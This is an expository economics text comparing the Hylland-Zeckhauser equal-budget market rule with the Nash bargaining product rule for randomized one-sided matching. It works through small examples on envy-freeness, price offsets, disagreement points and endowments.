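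The unit-demand constraint changes what agents buy. Vazirani and Yannakakis consider an agent with a budget of 1 who values one good at 10 and another at 2, when their prices are 2 and 0.1. The cheap good gives her 20 units of utility per unit of money and the expensive one only 5, so with no limit on quantity she would spend everything on the cheap good. If she may hold only one unit in total, a full unit of the cheap good leaves most of her budget unspent, and a full unit of the expensive one costs twice her budget. Her best bundle is 9/19 of the expensive good and 10/19 of the cheap one, which uses her whole budget and gives her a utility of about 5.8.

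If the price of the cheap good rises to 0.2, the agent buys more of it, 5/9 instead of 10/19. The higher price leaves her less money for the expensive good, so she buys less of that and makes up the difference with the cheap one. Hylland and Zeckhauser noticed that raising the price of a scarce good can therefore increase demand for it. Finding the right prices is hard in general.

### Two agents who want the same good

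In the two-agent market, the HZ prices are 2 for good 1 and 0 for good 2. At a price of 1 or less for good 1, each agent would buy all of it. At a higher price p, with good 2 free, each can afford a share of 1/p, and the two shares sum to one only if p = 2. Each agent gets half of each good, and their utilities are 1.5 and 0.5.

Both agents make the same purchases because their utilities differ only by a constant. Shifting or rescaling an agent's utilities leaves the set of HZ equilibria unchanged, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme*.

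The product rule gave good 1 to agent 2 with certainty. At common prices, agent 2 would need a larger budget than agent 1 for this allocation to arise, because with equal budgets agent 1 could also afford good 1 and would buy it.

### How the rule treats different preferences

Under the HZ rule, agents with different preferences usually buy different lotteries, even though the outcome in the two-agent market looks like a coin toss. In the market with three jobs, where only the third person places a high value on job B, prices of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C clear the market. The first two people each buy a half chance of A and a half chance of C, and the third buys B with certainty. This is the trade that made all three better off than choosing in random order.

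Hylland and Zeckhauser also worked through a market with 21 people and three positions, each with seven places. The prices are 10/7 for A, 8/7 for B and 0 for C, and the people buy only three different lotteries:

| Number of people | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7/10 | 0 | 3/10 |
| 8 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One of the eight people who buy B prefers A, valuing A at 100, B at 86 and C at 0. This person buys B because a 7/8 chance of it gives an expected utility of 75.25, whereas a 7/10 chance of A would give only 70. Equal budgets give people equal opportunities to buy, but they don't guarantee equally good results. The three people who most want C get it for certain and pay nothing, while nobody else has more than a 7/8 chance of their first choice. Hylland and Zeckhauser did not think this unfair, since the three happen to want something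 that few others do.

### Why agents must take the cheapest of their best bundles

In a linear Fisher market, an agent can always gain by buying more, so each of her best bundles costs her whole budget. With the unit-demand constraint, she may have money left over and nothing useful to spend it on, and two equally good bundles can have different prices.

Suppose agent 1 values both goods at 1, and agent 2 values good 1 at 1 and good 2 at 0. At prices of 2 and 0, agent 2 can afford half of good 1. Agent 1 values the goods equally, so without the fourth condition she could buy the other half of good 1 and half of good 2. Each agent would then have a best affordable bundle, and the market would clear. But agent 2 would have only an even chance of getting the good she wants, even though agent 1 could swap her half of it for the rest of good 2 and be no worse off. The fourth condition makes agent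 1 take good 2, which is free. The price of good 1 then has to fall to 1 or below for the market to clear, and agent 2 gets good 1 for certain.

The proof of Pareto optimality also relies on this condition. Suppose another allocation makes someone better off and no one worse off. Anyone who gains must have a new bundle that costs more than 1, or she would have bought it already. Anyone whose utility stays the same must have a new bundle that costs at least as much as her old one, because she took the cheapest bundle that gave her that utility. The new bundles together therefore cost more than the old ones. But each allocation uses exactly one unit of every good, so the two totals must be equal, and no such improvement can exist.

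The HZ rule is envy-free for the same reason as the linear Fisher market. Every agent's bundle contains exactly one unit and costs at most 1, so each agent could have bought any other agent's bundle. She therefore values her own row of the table at least as highly as the average row, which is the equal share.

### Existence and uniqueness

Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that every market has at least one equilibrium of this kind. They used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that market-clearing prices exist. Their proof considers only prices at which at least one good is free, so that every agent can afford a full unit. This restriction does not matter, because an agent who must hold exactly one unit can afford the same bundles if every price's distance from 1 is scaled by the same factor. In the two-agent market, prices of 1.5 and 0.5 lead to the same purchases as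 2 and 0.

Equal budgets of artificial money can clear a market in which equal shares of every good cannot, though letting agents trade from equal shares might seem just as fair and easier to explain. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, position A has one place and position B has two, and two people prefer A while a third prefers B. Suppose each person starts with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. If A costs more than B, the two people who prefer A can afford only the 1/3 chance of it they each already have, and the other person doesn't want the remaining 1/3. If A costs no more than B, the two people each want a full place in A, but there is only one. If each person instead has a budget of 1 in artificial money, prices of 2 for A and 0 for B clear the market, giving the first two people an even chance of A or B and the third person B for certain.

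An equilibrium always exists, but there may be more than one. Chen and colleagues give a market with utilities of only 0, 0.5 and 1 that has several separate equilibria. Some agents may be better off in one and others in another, and equal budgets provide no reason to choose between them. The product rule avoids this problem because it determines every agent's utility.

### Envy-freeness as a test of equal treatment

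Duncan Foley's *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* (1967) introduced into economics the test of whether anyone prefers another person's bundle to their own. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called an allocation equitable if no one does, and fair if it is also efficient. Without the efficiency requirement, equal division would always count as fair. In this literature, a person envies her neighbour if she prefers the neighbour's bundle to her own, whatever she feels about it.

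The test is attractive because each agent judges all the bundles by her own preferences, so it respects differences in taste without comparing one person's utility with another's. In the two-agent market, the HZ rule gives agent 1 three times agent 2's utility, but this ratio depends on where each agent's utility scale starts. Whether agent 1 would rather have agent 2's lottery does not depend on her scale. For Hylland and Zeckhauser, the absence of envy follows from the more basic fact that equal budgets give everyone the same set of lotteries to choose from. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the idea central to his ideal of equality of resources in 1981, as the *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian explains.

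Equal starting positions are not enough to prevent envy. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman in which people start with equal shares and trade until no group could do better by trading only among its members. The outcome is efficient, and everyone is at least as well off as with an equal share, but some may still envy others. Common prices prevent this envy because everyone trades on the same terms.

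Under one condition, the converse holds in markets with a continuum of agents, so many that each one is negligible. Tröbst and Vazirani describe a 1992 theorem by Lin Zhou that if agents in such a market can always gain from some small change in their bundles, every envy-free and Pareto-optimal allocation is an equilibrium with equal incomes. Itai Ashlagi and Peng Shi proved a similar result for matching markets in 2016. Achieving both properties in such a market therefore requires equal budgets. But Antonio Miralles and Marek Pycia showed, also in 2016, that a large finite market can have envy-free, Pareto-optimal allocations that even approximately equal budgets would not produce.

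Critics have questioned whether envy-freeness deserves this much weight. Robert Sugden complained in 1984 that Varian's theory offers very little explanation of why its properties are desirable. Varian considered his definition only a minimal requirement, because it depends only on people's preferences and the goods available. Someone who has worked harder or contributed more may deserve a bundle that others envy. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues propose counting envy as justified only between people who started with the same resources.

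These objections have less force for dormitory rooms or school places, which the applicants did not produce and do not own. If some applicants have a stronger claim, the organiser can give them larger budgets. With budgets of 1.5 and 0.5 in the two-agent market, prices of 2 and 0 would give agent 1 a 75% chance of good 1 and agent 2 a 25% chance. Agent 2 would envy agent 1, but not the reverse, because an agent can always afford the bundle of someone with a smaller budget.

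## Why requiring exactly one good makes the product rule produce envy

In a linear Fisher market, maximising the product of utilities gives the same allocation as equal budgets and common prices, so no agent envies another. In the two-agent matching market, the product rule gave good 1 to agent 2 for certain, and agent 1 valued that good at twice her own. The unit-demand constraint causes this difference. Under the product rule, it has the same effect as giving some agents smaller budgets than others.

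### Prices and offsets

In a Fisher market, the price of good j is the highest ratio u_ij/w_i across agents, where w_i is agent i's utility. The proof relied on agents being able to give another agent a little of a good and take nothing in return. In a matching market, this would leave one agent with less than a full unit and the other with more, so agents can only swap.

Suppose agent i gives agent k a tiny amount of good j and takes the same amount of good l in return. Under proportional fairness, the two percentage changes in utility cannot sum to more than zero, so

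(u_ij − u_il)/w_i ≥ (u_kj − u_kl)/w_k.

This compares how much each agent prefers good j to good l, as a proportion of her utility. Adding the same amount to all of one agent's ratios u_ij/w_i would not change the comparison. Prices can account for the differences between goods, but we need another number, the agent's price offset q_i, for the overall level of her ratios.

Panageas and colleagues derive prices and offsets from the program that maximises the sum of the logarithms of utilities. Each constraint in the program has a multiplier, which measures how fast the maximum would change if the organiser changed the constraint slightly. The price p_j is the multiplier on the constraint that the shares of good j sum to one, and q_i is the multiplier on agent i's unit-demand constraint. At the allocation with the largest product:

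- p_j + q_i ≥ u_ij/w_i for every agent i and every good j;
- p_j + q_i = u_ij/w_i whenever x_ij is positive.

Conversely, if some prices and offsets satisfy both conditions, the allocation has the largest product. Let v_i be the agents' utilities in any other allocation. By the first condition, Σ v_i/w_i is at most the sum of all the prices and offsets, which is n by the second condition. So Σ v_i/w_i ≤ n, which is the definition of proportional fairness.

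Adding 1 to every price and subtracting 1 from every offset does not affect either condition. We can therefore set the lowest price to zero. No offset is then negative, because utilities are non-negative.

### What each agent spends

Multiplying the second condition by x_ij and summing over all goods gives

Σ_j p_j x_ij + q_i Σ_j x_ij = Σ_j u_ij x_ij/w_i.

Agent i's shares sum to one, and the right-hand side is w_i/w_i = 1. Therefore

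Σ_j p_j x_ij = 1 − q_i.

At the common prices, agent i's bundle costs 1 − q_i, and no one-unit bundle within that budget is worth more to her. By the first condition, good j is worth at most w_i(p_j + q_i) to her, so a one-unit bundle is worth at most w_i times the sum of its cost and q_i. If the bundle costs no more than 1 − q_i, this is at most w_i, the value of her own bundle. By the same inequality, any one-unit bundle worth w_i to her costs at least 1 − q_i, so hers is one of the cheapest with that value.

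The product rule's allocation therefore meets every condition of a Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibrium except possibly equal budgets. Tröbst and Vazirani show that every Pareto-optimal allocation is an equilibrium for some set of budgets, so meeting the other conditions is not by itself a reason to choose the product rule. An allocation that gives one agent everything she wants without regard to the others could also meet them.

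In the two-agent market, where the product rule gives each agent a utility of 1, prices of 1 and 0 and offsets of 1 and 0 satisfy the conditions:

| | Price + offset, good 1 | u_i1/w_i | Price + offset, good 2 | u_i2/w_i | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 + 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 + 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1 has no money and gets the free good, while agent 2 has a budget of 1 and buys good 1. If each had a budget of 1/2, each would buy half of good 1 at the same prices, as under the HZ rule. The two rules therefore differ here only in how they divide the money.

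### When unequal budgets lead to envy

An agent can afford the bundle of anyone whose budget is no larger than hers. She can therefore envy only agents with larger budgets, who are the agents with smaller offsets, and the agent with the smallest offset envies nobody. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) calls an allocation "equal-type envy-free" if agents with identical budgets do not envy each other. Fisher markets have this property even when budgets differ across agents.

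Without the unit-demand constraint there are no offsets, so every budget is 1 and nobody envies anybody. Equal offsets are also enough. If every offset is the same number q below 1, every budget is 1 − q, and dividing all the prices by 1 − q turns the allocation into an HZ equilibrium. (If every offset is 1, all the goods are free and everyone gets her favourite.)

Budgets can also differ without causing envy. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value good a at 1 and goods b, c and d at 0, while agents 3 and 4 value b at 2 and the other goods at 1. The product rule gives agents 1 and 2 each a 1/2 chance of a, and agents 3 and 4 each a 1/2 chance of b. Whoever misses out gets c or d. The prices are 2 for a, 2/3 for b and 0 for c and d. Agents 1 and 2 have budgets of 1, while agents 3 and 4 have offsets of 2/3 and budgets of 1/3. Agents 3 and 4 don't envy agents 1 and 2, because they value those agents'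 chances at 1 and their own at 1.5. The HZ rule produces the same allocation, with equal budgets and a price of 2 for both a and b.

Envy therefore requires both a smaller budget and a preference for something that the larger budget bought.

### Why an agent who is content with an unwanted good gets little

At least one good has a price of zero. Let f_i be the most that agent i could get from a free good. By the first condition, her offset is at least f_i/w_i, so her budget is at most

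1 − f_i/w_i = (w_i − f_i)/w_i.

If an agent has some chance of getting her best free good, her budget equals the fraction of her utility that exceeds what she could have had for free. Agent 1's whole utility comes from good 2, which is free because agent 2 does not want it, so her budget is zero. Agent 2 gets no utility from the free good, and her budget is 1.

The product rule weighs each gain against the utility an agent already has, and agent 1 gets a utility of 1 from good 2. She gets no chance of the good that both agents prefer because she would be fairly happy without it.

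A defender of the rule could reply that good 2 is a real benefit to agent 1 and should count against her claim to good 1. In the Fisher market with equal budgets, she also has to pay for good 2. She spends 2/3 of her budget on it, even though nobody else wants it, and still does not envy agent 2. However, everyone in that market faces the same price of 2/3, whereas an offset applies to only one agent.

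Panageas and colleagues treat p_j + q_i as agent i's personal price for good j. Every agent then spends exactly 1. Agent 1 faces prices of 2 and 1 for the two goods, and agent 2 faces prices of 1 and 0. Agent 1 would buy good 1 if she could buy at agent 2's prices. We can therefore describe the same allocation using either equal budgets and personal prices or unequal budgets and common prices. The proof of envy-freeness requires both equal budgets and common prices.

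In the Fisher market's allocation, agent 1 has a quarter of good 1 and all of good 2. To hold exactly one unit, she must give up a quarter of a unit. Giving up her share of good 1 would make both agents' utilities 1, with a product of 1. Giving up a quarter of good 2 instead would make the utilities 1.25 and 0.75, with a product of about 0.94. The product rule therefore takes away her whole share of good 1. The HZ rule doubles that share to a half, because good 2 becomes free and she can spend her whole budget on good 1.

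### Spending as if money had another use

Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, explain the difference between the rules by what agents would buy. With a fixed budget, an agent picks the bundle with the highest utility among those she can afford. Under the product rule, her bundle maximises the logarithm of her utility minus the bundle's cost, and they call this bundle her Gale demand. She therefore spends as though she could use any leftover money elsewhere.

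The two kinds of demand coincide when doubling a bundle doubles its utility, as in the linear Fisher market. Suppose a bundle costs c and gives utility u. Buying s times as much gives log(su) − sc, which is largest when s = 1/c, so the agent spends 1 whatever the prices are. The unit-demand constraint prevents her from scaling up a bundle that costs less than 1.

In the two-agent market, with prices of 1 for good 1 and 0 for the other good, a share t of good 1 gives agent 1 a utility of 1 + t and costs t. Her log utility minus cost, log(1 + t) − t, falls as t rises from zero, so her Gale demand contains none of good 1. For agent 2, the same quantity is log t − t, which rises until t reaches 1, so agent 2's Gale demand contains all of good 1. With a fixed budget of 1, both agents would buy all of good 1.

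The earlier example from Vazirani and Yannakakis, of an agent who values two goods at 10 and 2 when their prices are 2 and 0.1, shows the difference in a less extreme case. With a budget of 1, she would buy:

| | Units of the expensive good | Units of the cheap good | Money spent | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher market | 0 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| HZ rule | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Product rule | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.625 | 4.2 |

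Under the product rule, she stops buying the expensive good when the gain in the logarithm of her utility would be worth less than it costs. This leaves her with 0.375 unspent, which equals her offset. Under the HZ rule, unspent money is worthless to her, so she keeps buying the expensive good until her money runs out.

Garg and colleagues prove their results for a much wider class of utilities, which includes matching markets as a special case. The two rules can also diverge when an agent has no use for more than a certain amount of each good. Requiring exactly one unit is therefore one example of a more general problem, which can arise whenever utility does not grow in proportion to the bundle. Even then, the product rule gives each agent at least half the utility she could buy with a full budget at its prices.

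### What counts as good value under each rule

In all three cases, an agent's bundle contains only the goods that give her the best value for money, but Panageas and colleagues show that the measure of value differs:

| | Measure of good j's value to agent i | Total units | Cost at common prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Fisher market | u_ij/p_j | Any | 1 |
| HZ rule | (u_ij − μ_i)/p_j | 1 | At most 1 |
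| Product rule | u_ij/(p_j + q_i) | 1 | 1 − q_i |

The number μ_i is agent i's utility offset. In Vazirani and Yannakakis's example, subtracting μ_i ≈ 1.58 from both utilities leaves each good with about 4.21 units of utility per unit of money under the HZ rule. The agent is then willing to buy both goods and can choose a mixture that totals one unit and costs 1.

Under the product rule, adding q_i = 0.375 to both prices also makes the two goods equally good value, again at about 4.21. The HZ rule subtracts its offset from utilities and leaves the agent's budget at 1, but the product rule charges its offset on the one unit she must hold. This charge uses up 0.375 of her budget before she pays the common price of any good. Agents with different utilities pay different charges, so agents who start with equal budgets have unequal amounts left to spend at the common prices.

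### Which constraints break the link with equal budgets

Only some constraints on what an agent may hold have this effect. *Fisher Markets with Linear Constraints* (Jalota, Pavone and colleagues, 2021) studies markets in which each agent faces extra limits on her bundle, such as a cap on her total holdings or a requirement that a school keep its intake from different groups in certain proportions. The paper shows that adding such limits to the product program can leave agents with unspent money at the resulting prices, so the prices do not form an equilibrium with the original budgets.

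Calculating what agents spend shows which constraints cause this. Suppose a constraint requires some weighted sum of an agent's shares to be at most b, and its multiplier is r. Multiplying the optimality condition by her shares and summing now gives a cost of 1 − rb. If b = 0, she spends her whole budget. This is the case when she must hold at least as much of good 1 as of good 2, because doubling a bundle that meets this constraint gives another that does. The unit-demand constraint requires her shares to sum to one, so b = 1 and she spends 1 − q_i.

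Jalota and colleagues restore the original budgets by giving agents different weights in the sum of logarithms. With equal budgets of 1, each agent's weight is 1 plus the sum of her multipliers, each multiplied by its b. In the two-agent market, agent 1 has a weight of 3 and agent 2 has a weight of 1. If t is agent 1's share of good 1, the weighted product is (1 + t)³(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2. This is the HZ allocation, and the prices are the HZ prices of 2 and 0.

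Jalota and colleagues interpret the weights as giving priority to agents whose constraints bind more tightly. Their theorem assumes that each agent also wants some good that none of her extra constraints covers. No such good exists in a matching market, where the unit-demand constraint covers every good, but the calculation still works for these two agents. The weights are hard for an organiser to set because they depend on the multipliers, which depend on the weights. Equal weights are simple to state in advance, but they don't generally produce equal budgets.

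### Two meanings of "demand constraint"

Panageas and colleagues write that the HZ rule is envy-free and that the models based on Nash bargaining are not, "due to the presence of demand constraints". Both rules, however, require each agent to receive exactly one good. Hosseini and Vazirani start from a single problem with unit demand and obtain the HZ rule by solving it with prices and the product rule by solving it with bargaining.

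"Demand" can mean how much an agent must receive or what she would choose to buy. The unit-demand constraint uses the first sense, since it requires each agent to receive exactly one good, and it explains why the product rule is envy-free in the Fisher market but not in a matching market. The HZ rule remains envy-free in a matching market because it uses demand in the second sense, giving each agent the best bundle she can buy when all agents have equal budgets and face the same prices.

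The product program does not include this requirement. In the Fisher market, the allocation with the largest product meets it anyway, because each agent's Gale demand costs exactly 1. With the unit-demand constraint added, that allocation is no longer guaranteed to meet it, and the bargaining formulation has no other condition that would rule out envy. Aziz and Brown likewise warn that the HZ rule is not simply the product rule with a size constraint added.

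They also describe a case in which the product rule gives the same utilities as the HZ rule despite the unit-demand constraint. In this case, every agent values each good at either 1 or 0, and the disagreement point is zero. The offsets explain why there is no envy. An agent whose utility is below 1 has some chance of getting a good that is worth nothing to her. The price of that good plus her offset must therefore be zero, so her offset is zero and she has a full budget of 1. An agent whose utility is 1 may have a smaller budget, but she is certain to get a good she values at 1, so nobody else's chances could be worth more to her.

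## How the zero point of utility changes the outcome

The product rule compares proportional gains, so its outcome depends on the zero point of each agent's utility scale. In the two-agent market, agent 1 values the goods at 2 and 1. Values of 1 and 0 would represent the same preferences over lotteries, but if she reported them, the product rule would give her half of good 1 instead of none. The HZ rule gives her half in both cases.

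### Adding a constant to one agent's utilities

Adding h to an agent's utility for every good raises her expected utility from a bundle by h times the number of units in it. Under the HZ rule, every bundle she may buy contains exactly one unit, so her utility from each rises by h and her favourite stays the same. Multiplying her utilities by a positive number doesn't change her favourite either. Vazirani and Yannakakis use this argument to prove that neither change affects which prices and shares form an HZ equilibrium.

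The argument depends on the unit-demand constraint. In the linear Fisher market, bundles differ in size, and adding a constant to the values changes the outcome even with equal budgets. If agent 1 values the goods at 2 and 1, she gets a quarter of good 1. In Aziz and Brown's version, she values them at 3 and 2 and gets only a sixth. Zero has a natural meaning in the Fisher market because an agent could end up with no goods. In a matching market everyone gets a good, so no allocation provides a natural zero.

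Suppose agent 1 values the goods at 1 + h and h, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 0 as before. If t is agent 1's share of good 1, the product of utilities is (h + t)(1 − t). The product rule maximizes this, so it sets t = (1 − h)/2 if h is at most 1, and t = 0 if h is larger.

| h | Agent 1's utilities | t under the product rule | t under the HZ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
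| 1/2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In every row, agent 1 gains one unit of utility from swapping good 2 for good 1, but as h rises, that unit becomes a smaller fraction of what she already has.

### Why this is consistent with Nash's invariance axiom

Hosseini and Vazirani state Nash's invariance axiom for added constants as well as for rescaling. If we add a constant to an agent's utilities, her utility at the solution should rise by that constant, so the allocation should stay the same. The table seems to contradict this.

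However, the disagreement point is also a utility, so it has to shift when the other utilities do. If agent i's disagreement utility is d_i and an allocation gives her v_i, the rule maximises the product of the gains v_i − d_i. Replacing (2, 1) by (1, 0) lowers agent 1's utility by 1 in every allocation. If her disagreement utility also falls by 1, from 0 to −1, her gain is still 1 + t and the rule still chooses t = 0. If it stays at 0, her gain is t, and the bargaining problem is different because getting good 2 is now no better for her than no agreement.

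When the same constant is added to an agent's utilities and disagreement point, Nash bargaining and HZ both leave the allocation unchanged and raise the agent's utility by that constant. The two rules respond differently only because the basic bargaining model of a matching market fixes the disagreement point at zero, whatever utilities the agents report. Hosseini and Vazirani argue that neither rule reduces to the other, because Nash's solution shifts with an agent's utilities while an HZ equilibrium does not change, but this compares utilities under Nash bargaining with prices and shares under HZ.

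Setting the disagreement point at zero utility is reasonable if zero stands for a real outcome, such as having no room. The organiser can then find where each student's scale starts by asking her to compare lotteries that include this outcome. A student with a utility of 2 for the large room and 1 for the small room would be indifferent between the small room and an even chance of the large room or no room. A student with utilities of 1 and 0 would find the small room no better than having none, which is a reason to give her the large one. But the organiser would have to ask students about an outcome that no allocation includes. If zero doesn't stand for a real outcome, agent 1's share of good 1 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

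### Setting zero at each agent's worst good

The organiser could set every agent's zero point by subtracting the agent's utility for her worst good from all her utilities. In the two-agent market, this turns (2, 1) into (1, 0), and both rules give t = 1/2.

This always works if agents only sort goods into those they like and those they don't, since Aziz and Brown's equivalence between the two rules then applies. They also show that a simpler procedure gives the same utilities. For each group of agents, it divides the number of goods that at least one member likes by the number of members. The group with the lowest ratio, or the largest such group if several tie, faces the most competition, so each member gets an amount of the goods she likes equal to that ratio. The procedure then removes the group and its goods and repeats. Once all the remaining agents can get a full unit of goods they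 like, they do. Unclaimed goods then bring everyone's total up to one.

Suppose there are five goods, a to e, and five agents. Agent 1 likes only a, agent 2 likes a and b, and agents 3, 4 and 5 like only b. The last three agents share one good, the lowest ratio of goods to agents, so each gets 1/3 of b. Agents 1 and 2 each get half of a, and goods c, d and e bring every agent's total to one unit. At HZ prices of 2 for a, 3 for b and 0 for the rest, everyone can afford exactly these shares. Agent 2 likes a and b equally, so she buys the cheaper one, and no agent envies another.

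Aziz and Brown extend the result to agents who each have their own two utility levels, such as 2 and 1. The organiser must first replace each agent's higher value with 1 and lower value with 0. Without this step, the product rule chooses t = 0 in the two-agent market.

With three levels, setting the worst good to zero no longer prevents envy. Consider this market:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
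| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every agent already values her worst good at zero. The product rule gives good 2 to agent 1, good 1 to agent 2 and good 3 to agent 3, so each has a utility of 1. This is proportionally fair because no matching has a total utility above 3. But agent 1 values agent 2's good at 2, twice as much as her own. Under the HZ rule, with prices of 2, 0 and 0, agents 1 and 2 would each get half of good 1 and half of good 2.

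Agents 1 and 2 face the same choice here as in the two-agent market, since agent 3 takes only good 3, which neither of them wants. But adding agent 3 and good 3 reduces agent 1's share of good 1 from a half to zero, because agent 1's utility is now measured from good 3, which she has no chance of getting. The more agent 1 prefers good 2 to good 3, the weaker her claim to good 1. Under the HZ rule, her share of good 1 is the same with or without agent 3.

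### Setting zero at the equal share

*A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) argues that the disagreement point should be a matching, since every agent must receive a good. The agents have equal claims to the goods, so the paper uses a matching drawn uniformly at random. Agent i's disagreement utility is then her average utility for the n goods, d_i = (1/n) Σ_j u_ij, which is also what she would get from an equal share of every good.

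Setting each agent's zero point at her utility from the equal share has two advantages. No agent can end up worse off than with the equal share, because the rule considers only allocations in which every gain is non-negative. And adding a constant to an agent's utilities raises her average by the same constant, so her gains stay the same. The product rule is then unaffected by shifts as well as rescaling, just like the HZ rule.

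In the two-agent market, the disagreement utilities are 1.5 and 0.5. Only t = 1/2 gives both agents at least this much, so the rule must choose it. More generally, if the agents' utilities differ only in the zero and unit of their scales, everyone gets the equal share. Abebe and colleagues point out that this can seem odd. If every agent values good 1 at more than 1 and all the other goods at exactly 1, they all get the same chance of good 1, even if one values it at 100 and the rest at 1.01. The HZ rule does the same. Someone who thinks that the agent who values good 1 at 100 deserves a better chance of getting it needs a zero point that means the same thing for everyone.

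In the three-agent market, the equal share gives the agents utilities of 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Agent 3 still gets good 3. If x is agent 1's share of good 1, her gain over the equal share is x and agent 2's is 2/3 − x, so the product of the gains is largest at x = 1/3. Agent 1 then has a utility of 4/3, but she values agent 2's shares at 5/3. Moving the disagreement point reduces her envy from a factor of 2 to 1.25 but does not remove it.

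Measuring gains from the equal share can also create envy where there was none. In the market where agents 1 to 5 like {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b} and {b}, the equal share gives agent 2 a utility of 0.4 and everyone else 0.2. If agent 2 gets a share y of good a and none of b, her gain is y − 0.4 and agent 1's is 0.8 − y. The product of these gains is largest at y = 0.6, so agent 1 gets 0.4 of good a and values agent 2's share at 1.5 times her own. Agents 3, 4 and 5 still get 1/3 of b each. Giving some of b to agent 2 would lower the product of all five gains, because her gain is 0.2 and theirs are about 0.13 each, so the same amount of b is a larger fraction of their gains.

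*One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* gives an interpretation that explains this envy. Under the product rule with disagreement utilities d_i, agent i behaves like a buyer with v_i/(v_i − d_i) units of money at prices that include her offset. Of this, one unit pays for her gain over disagreement, and the rest pays for the disagreement utility itself. An agent with a higher disagreement utility therefore has more to spend for the same gain. In the five-agent market all the offsets are zero, so everyone faces common prices of 5 for a, 7.5 for b and 0 for the rest:

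| | Likes | Equal share's utility | Final utility | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | a, b | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 | b | 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.5 |

Agents 1 and 2 both spend all their money on good a, but agent 2 has 50% more money than agent 1. The equal share is worth more to agent 2 because she values the portion of good b it includes. This strengthens her claim to a, even though she ends up with none of b.

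### Which disagreement point lies behind the finding of envy

Aziz and Brown prove that the product rule matches the HZ rule when all utilities are 1 or 0 and the disagreement point is zero. They also find that the Nash bargaining solution violates envy-freeness even for such utilities when the disagreement point is the equal share. Their abstract reports the violation without mentioning the disagreement point, so it seems to contradict the proof.

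Their example also has five agents, who like {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b} and {c, d, e}, respectively. When the disagreement point is the equal share, agent 1 gets 9/20 of a, while agent 2 gets 11/20 of a and 1/10 of b. Agent 1 therefore envies agent 2 by a factor of 11/9, or about 1.22. When the disagreement point is zero, the first four agents each have a utility of 1/2, agent 5 has a utility of 1, and no agent envies another.

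When utilities are 0/1, an organiser can avoid envy by setting the disagreement point to zero. This also gives everyone at least the equal share, since the HZ rule does. Aziz and Brown expect their negative results to hold for "any other disagreement point", but their own theorem shows that this is wrong for zero.

### When agents already own something

In some markets, the obvious alternative to an agreement is that agents keep what they already have. Students living in a dormitory could keep their rooms, and teachers who want to change schools could stay where they are. Each agent's endowment is then her row in the existing allocation, and her disagreement utility is her utility from that row. The equal share is the special case in which everyone owns 1/n of every good.

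Panageas and colleagues call this extension of the bargaining model "fairly easy". The organiser subtracts a number from each agent's utility and then solves the same kind of convex program, and nobody is worse off than with her endowment. They assume that some allocation makes everyone strictly better off, because otherwise at least one gain is zero and the logarithm is undefined. If some agents cannot gain, the organiser can guarantee them their disagreement utilities and maximise the product of the other agents' gains.

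The HZ rule can also be extended to agents with endowments. Each agent sells her endowment at the market prices and uses the proceeds as her budget. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* shows that when an equilibrium exists, it is Pareto-optimal and no agent does worse than with her endowment, since she can always buy it back.

No rule can guarantee both that no agent loses by taking part and that no agent envies another. If two agents own one good each and both prefer agent 2's good, either agent 1 envies agent 2 or agent 2 loses by taking part. A weaker requirement is that agents with the same endowment do not envy each other. The HZ extension meets it because equal endowments produce equal budgets. The product rule violates it in the five-agent market when every agent owns an equal share of every good.

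Ownership also affects the outcome differently under the two approaches. Suppose that agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 own goods a, b, c and d, respectively. Agents 1 and 3 want only b, and agents 2 and 4 want only a. Each agent gets utility 1 from the good she wants and 0 from any other. No agent wants her own good, so all the disagreement utilities are zero, and the product rule gives each agent a one-half chance of getting the good she wants. With prices of 1 for a and b and 0 for c and d, agents 1 and 2 swap goods, and agents 3 and 4 get nothing they want.

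Under the product rule, agents 1 and 2 could both do better by ignoring the others and swapping with each other. In an HZ equilibrium with endowments, no group can gain this way. The product rule only guarantees an owner what her endowment is worth to her, while the market also rewards her for what it is worth to others. The market's approach suits people who have a real right to trade their goods, but the product rule is easier to defend if people hold their current rooms by chance.

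### When no equilibrium exists

The market approach can fail altogether, as in Hylland and Zeckhauser's example with one place in position A and two in B, where everyone owned an equal share of the places. In the version in *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* (Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, 2019), the two people who prefer A have utilities of 100 for A and 1 for B, and the person who prefers B has the reverse. The disagreement utilities are 34, 34 and 67. The product rule still produces an allocation, giving the first two people an even chance of A or B and the third person B for certain, for utilities of 50.5, 50.5 and 100.

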